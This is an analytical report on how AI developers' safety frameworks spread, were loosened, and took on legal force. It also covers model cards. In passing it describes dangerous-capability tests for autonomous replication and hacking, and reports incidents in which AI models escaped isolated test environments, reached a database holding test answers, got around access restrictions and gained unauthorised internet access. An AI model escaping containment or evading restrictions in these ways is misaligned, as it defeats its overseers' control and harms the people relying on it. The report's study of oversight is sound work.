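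The researchers built four agents, three from GPT-4 and one from Claude, by connecting the models to programs that let them run commands. Each agent tried all 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. When a model refused a task as unethical, a staff member replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to help, and the run continued. The researchers wanted to measure what the models could do if they didn't refuse, because a criminal with enough access to a model might train it to stop refusing.

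The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions with almost no human help and wrote a plausible message, but it had researched someone else with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues thought the agents were far from being able to replicate, but they warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that better tools or further training could make the same model a more capable agent.

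At that stage the test belonged to an outside team, and neither company had published a policy on what it would do if an agent succeeded.

### Anthropic adds a score and an owner

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example in making biological weapons, or if it succeeded at 50% of a set of autonomy tasks. Anthropic developed the autonomy tests in consultation with ARC Evals.

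Anthropic promised that if a model reached level 3, the company would protect it well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it, and would release it only after expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get serious help from it in causing a catastrophe. If the required security was not ready, the company would pause training.

A model can become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic built in a safety margin. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in training methods. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase, and aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase short of danger. If danger begins at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning at 100. Anthropic would next test a model that passes at 99 units when it reaches 396, which leaves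 room to stop before 600. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because better tools can make even a finished model more capable.

The policy made one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out and for reporting any failures to the board each quarter. The board had to approve changes to the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Unlike many fairness tests, the autonomy test now had a threshold and someone responsible for it, so it depended less on the people who had invented it.

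The company could still resume training after an unwelcome score if it decided that the test had given its warning much too early, wrote new tests and updated the policy. That is sensible when a test is faulty, as the first tests in a new field were likely to be. But the company judging whether the test was faulty would also bear the cost of the pause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own versions

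OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if safeguards kept the risk at medium or below, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. A new Preparedness team would run the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group from across the company would advise the leadership and board. OpenAI also promised to test specially trained versions of its models without safeguards, to find out the worst they could do.

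Google DeepMind tested its models for dangerous capabilities before it wrote a policy. Its report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), covers tests of hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation and whether the models would modify the systems they ran on. Gemini could solve entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning. The company published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) write in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the company's Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work and had already tried its tests on the company's best models.

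| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse for weapons or hacking; autonomy and replication | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Hacking; biological weapons; autonomy; speeding up AI research |
| When to test | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major advance in methods | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of further training (as an aim) |
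| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium risk, no further development above high | Put release or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests |
| Who does the work | Responsible Scaling Officer | Preparedness team | Frontier Safety Team |

Google DeepMind left itself the most room, because it could respond to a warning with more testing instead of a pause.

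Companies can set very different thresholds for the same risk. Google DeepMind's first hacking threshold was the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. To reach OpenAI's high level, a model had to develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carry out an entire operation against such targets from a detailed plan. A model that could break into thousands of poorly protected small businesses, but no harder targets, would cross Google DeepMind's threshold, while OpenAI might rate it as medium and release it.

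The companies also placed self-replication at different levels. Google DeepMind made it the first threshold for autonomy, whereas OpenAI put the ability to survive and replicate unaided at its highest level. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) compares the two approaches and likewise finds that they differ in detail but share similar concerns and both emphasize evaluations and red-teaming.

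### How much did they copy from one another?

The companies' own acknowledgements trace the idea behind Anthropic's policy and those of its rivals to ARC Evals. Anthropic wrote that ARC Evals' broader framework had inspired its approach, and in *UK AI Safety Summit* it credited the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting such policies. OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, but linked those words to a page on ARC Evals' website, not Anthropic's. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI had promised to track "autonomous replication and adaptation", ARC Evals' name for the ability it tested.

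Google DeepMind also drew on Kinniment and colleagues, whom its Gemini report cites for the self-proliferation tests. The company's first autonomy threshold closely resembles their definition: a model that acquires resources and runs copies of itself on rented hardware. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the company's framework followed the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* records that the British government had promoted policies under this name in 2023.

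The best evidence of borrowing is in the testing schedules. Three companies timed safety tests by multiples of effective compute, an idea they are unlikely to have had independently. Testing every three months is weaker evidence, since any business might choose that interval. Google DeepMind also had a safety margin like Anthropic's. It could have taken the idea from Anthropic, from ARC Evals or from conversations among specialists, but the published documents don't show which.

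The developers borrowed mostly from a common source, and each changed what it took. OpenAI added persuasion and rated models after applying safeguards, and Google DeepMind gave AI research its own thresholds. Rogers would have called these changes re-invention. Outsiders still regarded the results as one kind of policy. A critical forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, compares the three developers' policies and calls OpenAI's framework "OpenAI's RSP".

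DiMaggio and Powell distinguished imitation, professional influence and pressure from the state, and all three probably contributed here. A rival had published a policy, specialists at ARC Evals were advising on the tests, and the British government was asking for something similar.

The tests spread along with the policies. By 2024, OpenAI was running its own tests of autonomous replication, which had begun as an outside team's experiment. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% in 100 trials of these tests and failed all ten trials on machine-learning tasks from METR. But in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI later listed autonomous replication as a subject for research that did not yet meet its criteria for a tracked risk.

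### From three frameworks to twelve

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit held by Britain and South Korea. The signers listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep it below those thresholds. They were to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

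The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits signers to assign responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. Any company that kept this promise would have made someone responsible for its tests, as Anthropic had done.

The summit seems to have led developers to publish frameworks sooner. Google DeepMind published its framework the week before, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported. By Zhu's count, twelve developers now have one, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, so it can explain nine at most. It is the most likely explanation for companies such as Naver and G42, which had made no promise to the White House. But at least four of the original 16 signers are not among the twelve. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed in Seoul,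 but its staff did not publish a framework, written with Concordia AI, until November 2026.

### What the twelve frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve a great deal by adopting one another's promises.

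Most frameworks concentrate on risks defined in advance, typically weapons and hacking. Most companies score close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. No company scores as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that an outsider could not check. Some companies also judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, which could let the whole industry lower its standards, with each company citing the others as justification.

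The frameworks differ most over who is responsible. Combining the best score on each governance criterion gives 75%, while the median is 20%. Anthropic is the only company to describe something like an executive risk officer in detail. Seven companies score zero on internal audit. Many write that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, but don't make clear who would decide. Risk categories and thresholds evidently spread more easily than rules about who is responsible for a test and what must happen after its result.

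The differences between companies' scores are more informative than how far they all fall short of 100%, for three reasons. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their rules. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who contributed to the study, so a company that disagrees with him about good risk management will lose marks. Finally, the scores cover only what companies promise.

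### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice and California's law, SB 53, have since given these frameworks legal force. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that a signatory's framework must meet specified criteria for managing risk, and that a framework under SB 53 must also cover models used only inside the company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as one.

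For a developer that already had a framework, California's law mostly made its promises legally binding. A company that promises to test every new model for hacking ability before release, then skips a test, now risks a fine as well as the embarrassment it would have risked in 2023, although $1 million is little to a company that spends billions on computing. The law may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since a company that promises less has less to violate. The EU's approach should be less prone to this problem because a framework has to meet criteria that the developer did not write.

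The laws did add penalties and official oversight to existing practice. California's also covered internal use, which companies had treated as less important than public release in many of their voluntary promises. The laws also led companies to write new documents. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including cases where it goes further than the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Although legislators had taken the idea of a framework from companies, Zhu found that the document's promise to explain updates within thirty days follows California's statute almost word for word.

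Unlike China's rules for chatbot content, neither law sets a pass mark for hacking tests, so developers still have to decide how to interpret the results.

### How a result changed OpenAI's plans

In August 2026, OpenAI had to make such a decision about Astra, a model it was still developing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the case, which had five steps.

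1. The capability was hacking, one of three areas tracked in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.
2. The threshold was the critical level. A model reaches it if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.
3. OpenAI ran internal tests of Astra's hacking and its ability to write software.
4. Astra performed so well that OpenAI could not rule out the critical level. It did not classify the model as critical, and it continued testing.
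5. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored the rest more closely. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model's hacking ability before release.

OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a danger, which is the cautious way to use such a test. This follows the reasoning behind ARC Evals' tasks, where a model's failure was reassuring but its success needed a closer look. OpenAI defines the critical level in words, though, so its staff had to judge whether Astra's results came close enough. Anthropic's 50% mark in 2023 required less judgement, but it depended heavily on which tasks were on the list.

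A test result can also have a milder effect. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model that reached none of the company's critical levels but had improved markedly at hacking. The company started testing more often and sped up work on safeguards.

Astra's results contributed to a much larger delay. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the stricter security requirements had caused significant costs and delays, and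 that many Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

Astra was only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for stopping the training. The other was an accident in July, described in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual guardrails, and of a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra's results alone would have stopped the training. Even so, OpenAI's decision is stronger evidence that testing matters than any of the red-teaming exercises Feffer and colleagues examined.

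### Testing before staff use the model

The Hugging Face accident happened during a safety test, long before any public release. A test in the last week before launch would have come too late. The developer also has to make the test itself safe to run.

OpenAI had another problem with internal use that summer, after it gave some staff limited access to a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, including getting around restrictions on what it could access. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access.

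Companies differed on how much testing should come before internal use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), one company said that all outside tests for hacking and scheming came before broad use by its staff, while another said that outside tests finished only afterwards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, practical use by employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. OpenAI also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

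Anthropic and OpenAI had promised some of this in 2023. Anthropic committed to testing models during training and to applying some release safeguards when its own staff used them, and OpenAI committed to testing before, during and after training. The newer element is a review, similar to a release condition, that a model must pass before employees can use it for ordinary work.

OpenAI also set a condition for continuing training. Help Net Security reports that automated monitors watch models as they use tools, and that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem. If an alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

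These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. As in July, it stopped because of something a model had done rather than a test score. Of OpenAI's three interruptions between July and September, only the one in August was clearly due, even in part, to a dangerous-capability result. Such results seem most useful for deciding how strictly to contain a model, but developers also need monitoring to notice when the containment fails.

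Most of this work still takes place inside the companies, Kumari reported in November in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions to move a model from one stage to the next, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The word "may" allows some decisions to go ahead without the group's review.

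## How companies rewrote their testing commitments

A developer can make a promised test optional by changing "will" to "may" in its safety framework. Developers have loosened many of their commitments in similar ways since 2023, often without mentioning it in their own summaries of the changes. In a September 2026 study, Zhu measured how often this happened at the seven developers that have published more than one labelled version of their framework.

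### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu listed every commitment in one version of a framework, looked for its counterpart in the next, and noted any new ones. Twelve pairs of versions yielded 710 commitments. Suppose a framework promises, "We will test every new model for hacking ability and publish the results." The commitment is weaker if the next version says "may test", covers only major models or drops the promise to publish, and stronger if it adds an outside tester. If the next version adds an outside tester but drops the promise to publish, Zhu counts the commitment as weakened. New wording that leaves the duty the same does not count as a material change. Zhu also recorded commitments that disappeared, moved to another document or became recommendations.

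The next step was to read what the company had published about the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. A change is announced if a reader of this material would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the material mentions the subject but not the direction. Microsoft, for example, used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve, but its list of changes mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". A change is silent if the material doesn't mention the subject at all.

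Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% (58 of 86) if partly announced changes are counted as unannounced, and 31% (27 of 86) if they are not.

The table gives the results for every revision in the study. The "weaker" column includes commitments that the company removed or moved.

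| Revision | Weaker | Stronger | New | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
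| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the eight revisions that companies explained, 64% of the changes were silent by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. These rates exclude xAI, which published no explanation of any revision. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

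Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved one. But companies also added 173 commitments. Zhu gave every commitment equal weight, so Microsoft's change to less frequent discussions counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause training.

### Why weakenings are harder to spot

By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Large organisations divide work among so many specialists that nobody sees how small departures from the rules add up. The people who write a list of changes might likewise describe the ones they planned and overlook the rest. That would explain why the lists are incomplete, but not, in any obvious way, why they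 omit weakenings more often than strengthenings.

Decoupling does predict this difference, because a company that wants approval will say more about what it adds than about what it loosens. Zhu thinks decoupling fits the results better but does not infer that anyone meant to mislead. Whoever writes an announcement may simply be keener to describe the new measures.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the gap between 70% and 52% suggests. By the lenient measure, similar shares of weakenings (33%) and strengthenings (30%) were silent. Companies mentioned the subject of a change about as often whether they weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to make the direction clear when they weakened one. The finding therefore depends on how the study separates announced from partly announced changes, the distinction its coders disagreed on most.

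Apart from Zhu, those coders were all language models. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models then repeated the work as a check. On a sample of 50 commitments, two of them agreed closely with Zhu on whether each had changed and in which direction, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that weakenings predominated is therefore much more reliable than the lenient rate. Using Claude to assess Anthropic's documents is also awkward, although Anthropic's rates of silence were close to the average.

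The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 64% is high. Banks or airlines may be no better at listing changes to their own safety rules.

### Anthropic changes its tests, then its promise to pause

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the 2023 original's fixed autonomy tests and sixfold safety margin, and doubled the interval between tests to six months. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), signs that a model could replicate itself would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, but would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation.

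Anthropic had practical reasons for the change. It reviewed the policy's first year and found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some of them had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also said that, to meet the three-month schedule, teams had tested often when they could have been improving the tests. This account is believable for a first attempt. The sixfold margin required staff to predict how a model's abilities would grow with computing power, and Anthropic did not think the science was good enough to do so confidently.

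In version 2.0, Anthropic also softened its promise to pause. If the stricter safeguards were not ready, it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards. In its list of changes, Anthropic nevertheless said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu classifies this as a silent weakening. Part of the promise survived, and in version 2.2 Anthropic still promised to halt training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place.

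Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and it must then delay only while the lead lasts. The second is when all of its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The company also stopped requiring a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Instead, every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic also dropped its promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, a change that Zhu found was not mentioned in the announcement.

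Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, test results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that were quick to run, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models need, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

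Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds as its models approached it. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and too subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* abolished that threshold, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The next threshold is now the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April and again in July, when it conceded in version 3.4 that the threshold "has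 proven difficult to operationalize". It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so moving the threshold did not spare it that work.

### OpenAI narrows what it tests for

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

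Persuasion did not qualify because, OpenAI said, its harms fell outside the framework's definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. The company would instead rely on investigations of misuse and rules against using its products for political campaigning. This reasoning is coherent for a policy about catastrophes, but the decision was also convenient for OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, and under the old framework OpenAI could not release a model rated any higher.

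In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that covering persuasion had been one of the framework's strengths, because other developers' frameworks didn't. According to Zhu, Anthropic introduced provisional risk levels for a related risk, "harmful manipulation", in March 2026, but put them in the separate document it keeps for legal compliance.

OpenAI also gave itself more discretion over outside testing. In 2023 it promised to keep giving external researchers and governments access to its models for deeper red-teaming. In the 2025 text, it promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes.

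According to a footnote, also missing from the list, models fine-tuned or compressed from a model below the "high" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune (2025) reported. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

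Other changes look like improvements. OpenAI had judged its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It called this approach flawed and began assessing each safeguard separately. It also introduced automated tests because it was improving its models more often. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the company with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

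OpenAI was more open about its most contentious addition, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the "critical" level. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first critical model for hacking. Zhu's collection contains no version of the framework newer than 2025, so OpenAI seems to have reached the critical level before publishing the update.

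### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Google DeepMind's version 2.0 set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model would cross it if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 compares progress only with "historical rates". The company announced that it had sharpened its definitions, but Zhu found no mention of the missing figure in the announcement.

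Without the figure, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. However, the figure was only an example, and Anthropic's repeated rewrites suggest that this kind of acceleration is hard to define. The other change may matter more, because the new threshold applies only to a model that "has been used" to speed up research, and no longer to one that could be. Testing a model's capabilities before release can't show whether people have already used it this way.

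Google DeepMind also replaced a promise to update its safety arguments through red-teaming with a statement that it may update them if necessary. By the strict measure, it announced none of the 17 weakenings in version 3.0. Version 3.1, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

xAI had an unusually clear release condition, which required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. This was undemanding, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, but anyone could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with general criteria for accepting "systemic risk". That phrase also appears in EU law, so the company may have been adapting its framework to legal requirements. In August 2025 it had already dropped a promise that outsiders would red-team its safeguards. Zhu found no published explanation for either change.

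In its first framework, Naver aimed to test models every quarter, or sooner if a model's performance rose sixfold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published similar schedules, and the practice spread to several developers within a year. In July 2026 Naver replaced its schedule with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact. Anthropic had also abandoned its schedule by the summer of 2026.

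### What the law makes companies explain

California's law requires companies to justify each material change to a framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must reassess their framework at least every twelve months and write a changelog for each update, stating how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that neither set of rules requires a list of every commitment that changed. For example, a company could write that it had "refined its evaluation methods in light of experience" without saying that it now tests half as often.

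Companies explained three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and five afterward. The strict silent rate was 60% for the first three and 67% for the later five. These are too few revisions to show that the law failed, but there is no sign that it made companies more forthcoming. It is unclear whether xAI had to publicly explain its June 2026 revision, which also came after the law took effect, because the law does not define "material modification".

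Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Longer explanations are a poor substitute. By Zhu's strict measure, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 left out 67% of the changes despite running to more than 14,000 words, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of its version 3.1 left out 48%. A redline also shows every change, by marking each edit in a copy of the text. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly everything, so a plain list would help readers more.

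Legal duties can also weaken a voluntary practice. Microsoft cited "regulatory obligations" when it lengthened the interval between discussions of its framework to twelve months, the longest the EU code allows.

### Retreat or correction?

Some of these changes look like companies weakening their commitments under competitive pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now allow their rivals' conduct to affect their own safety decisions, which could lower standards across the industry.

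The same changes could also be corrections. The first frameworks made precise promises about tests that hardly anyone had run, and a company that finds a promise unworkable will usually make it less precise. A large share of the weakenings therefore fits either explanation.

Correction explains the changes to the methods and timing of tests better than retreat does, at least at Anthropic, which had tried to follow its own rules for a year and could describe where the rules had failed. Correction is a less convincing explanation for the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped before it ever had to choose between pausing and falling behind. The company had met its stricter safety level at what it called reasonable cost, but it expected competition to make the promise too hard to keep. Dropping the promise was a retreat, even though the company explained it openly.

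Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, are more sympathetic. They point out that the promise always had exceptions. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have required expensive safeguards or a pause.

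Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also stress that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. They still worry that other developers will copy the looser commitments but not the Risk Reports, which is a serious possibility because the frameworks have spread between companies from the start.

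However, a change in the text does not prove a change in practice. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei, the company's chief executive, still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but argued that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. No rule in the framework seems to have forced the delay, which Amodei described as a precaution.

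Firm commitments don't guarantee results either. Anthropic did not fully meet the sixfold margin, although it was a requirement. It also had a non-binding goal to build a red-teaming system that could find ways past its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work in both cases.

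## Model cards and the decline in reported tests of social effects

Model cards, unlike safety frameworks, began as a way to publish fairness results. Developers now issue a model card or system card with most major releases, and some are hundreds of pages long. But on average, developers reported less about bias and environmental impact in 2025 than in 2022.

### A two-page label for a model

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they presented in January 2019. They wanted anyone releasing a model to publish one or two pages on its purpose, testing and performance. Until then, people had often discovered a model's biases only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her colleagues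 then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

An overall score can hide errors like these. A face detector that finds 940 of 1,000 faces scores 94%, even if it misses 30 of the 50 faces that belong to darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for separate results for each relevant group and for combinations of traits, such as sex and skin type. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white and worked as secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in factory jobs.

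Mitchell and colleagues set no minimum score and let companies withhold proprietary details. They hoped that once cards were common, customers would use them to compare models, which would give developers a reason to publish good ones.

### How the card spread

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which built model cards into the pages where developers share their models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers upload the card as a text file alongside the model. The standard template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, which developers may leave blank. The practice moved with a person, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect, but the website probably did more to spread it by making a card easy to add for everyone who uploaded a model.

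System cards extended the idea from a single model to a whole product, which may combine a model with filters, instructions and other software. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a version that Meta researchers proposed in 2022. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023 and has since published them for most of its major models. Mitchell's card was meant to help a customer decide whether a model suited a particular job, whereas a system card mostly describes the dangers its developer looked for and the safeguards it added.

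Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). This much detail hasn't made models easy to compare. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) complains that developers often run different tests, or run the same test with different versions, tools and settings.

The short card still works well for a model that performs a single task. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card with test results for a program that recognises images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell was among those who welcomed it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that online platforms had relied on a handful of such programs, whose makers published very little about how well they worked.

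### Cards without test results

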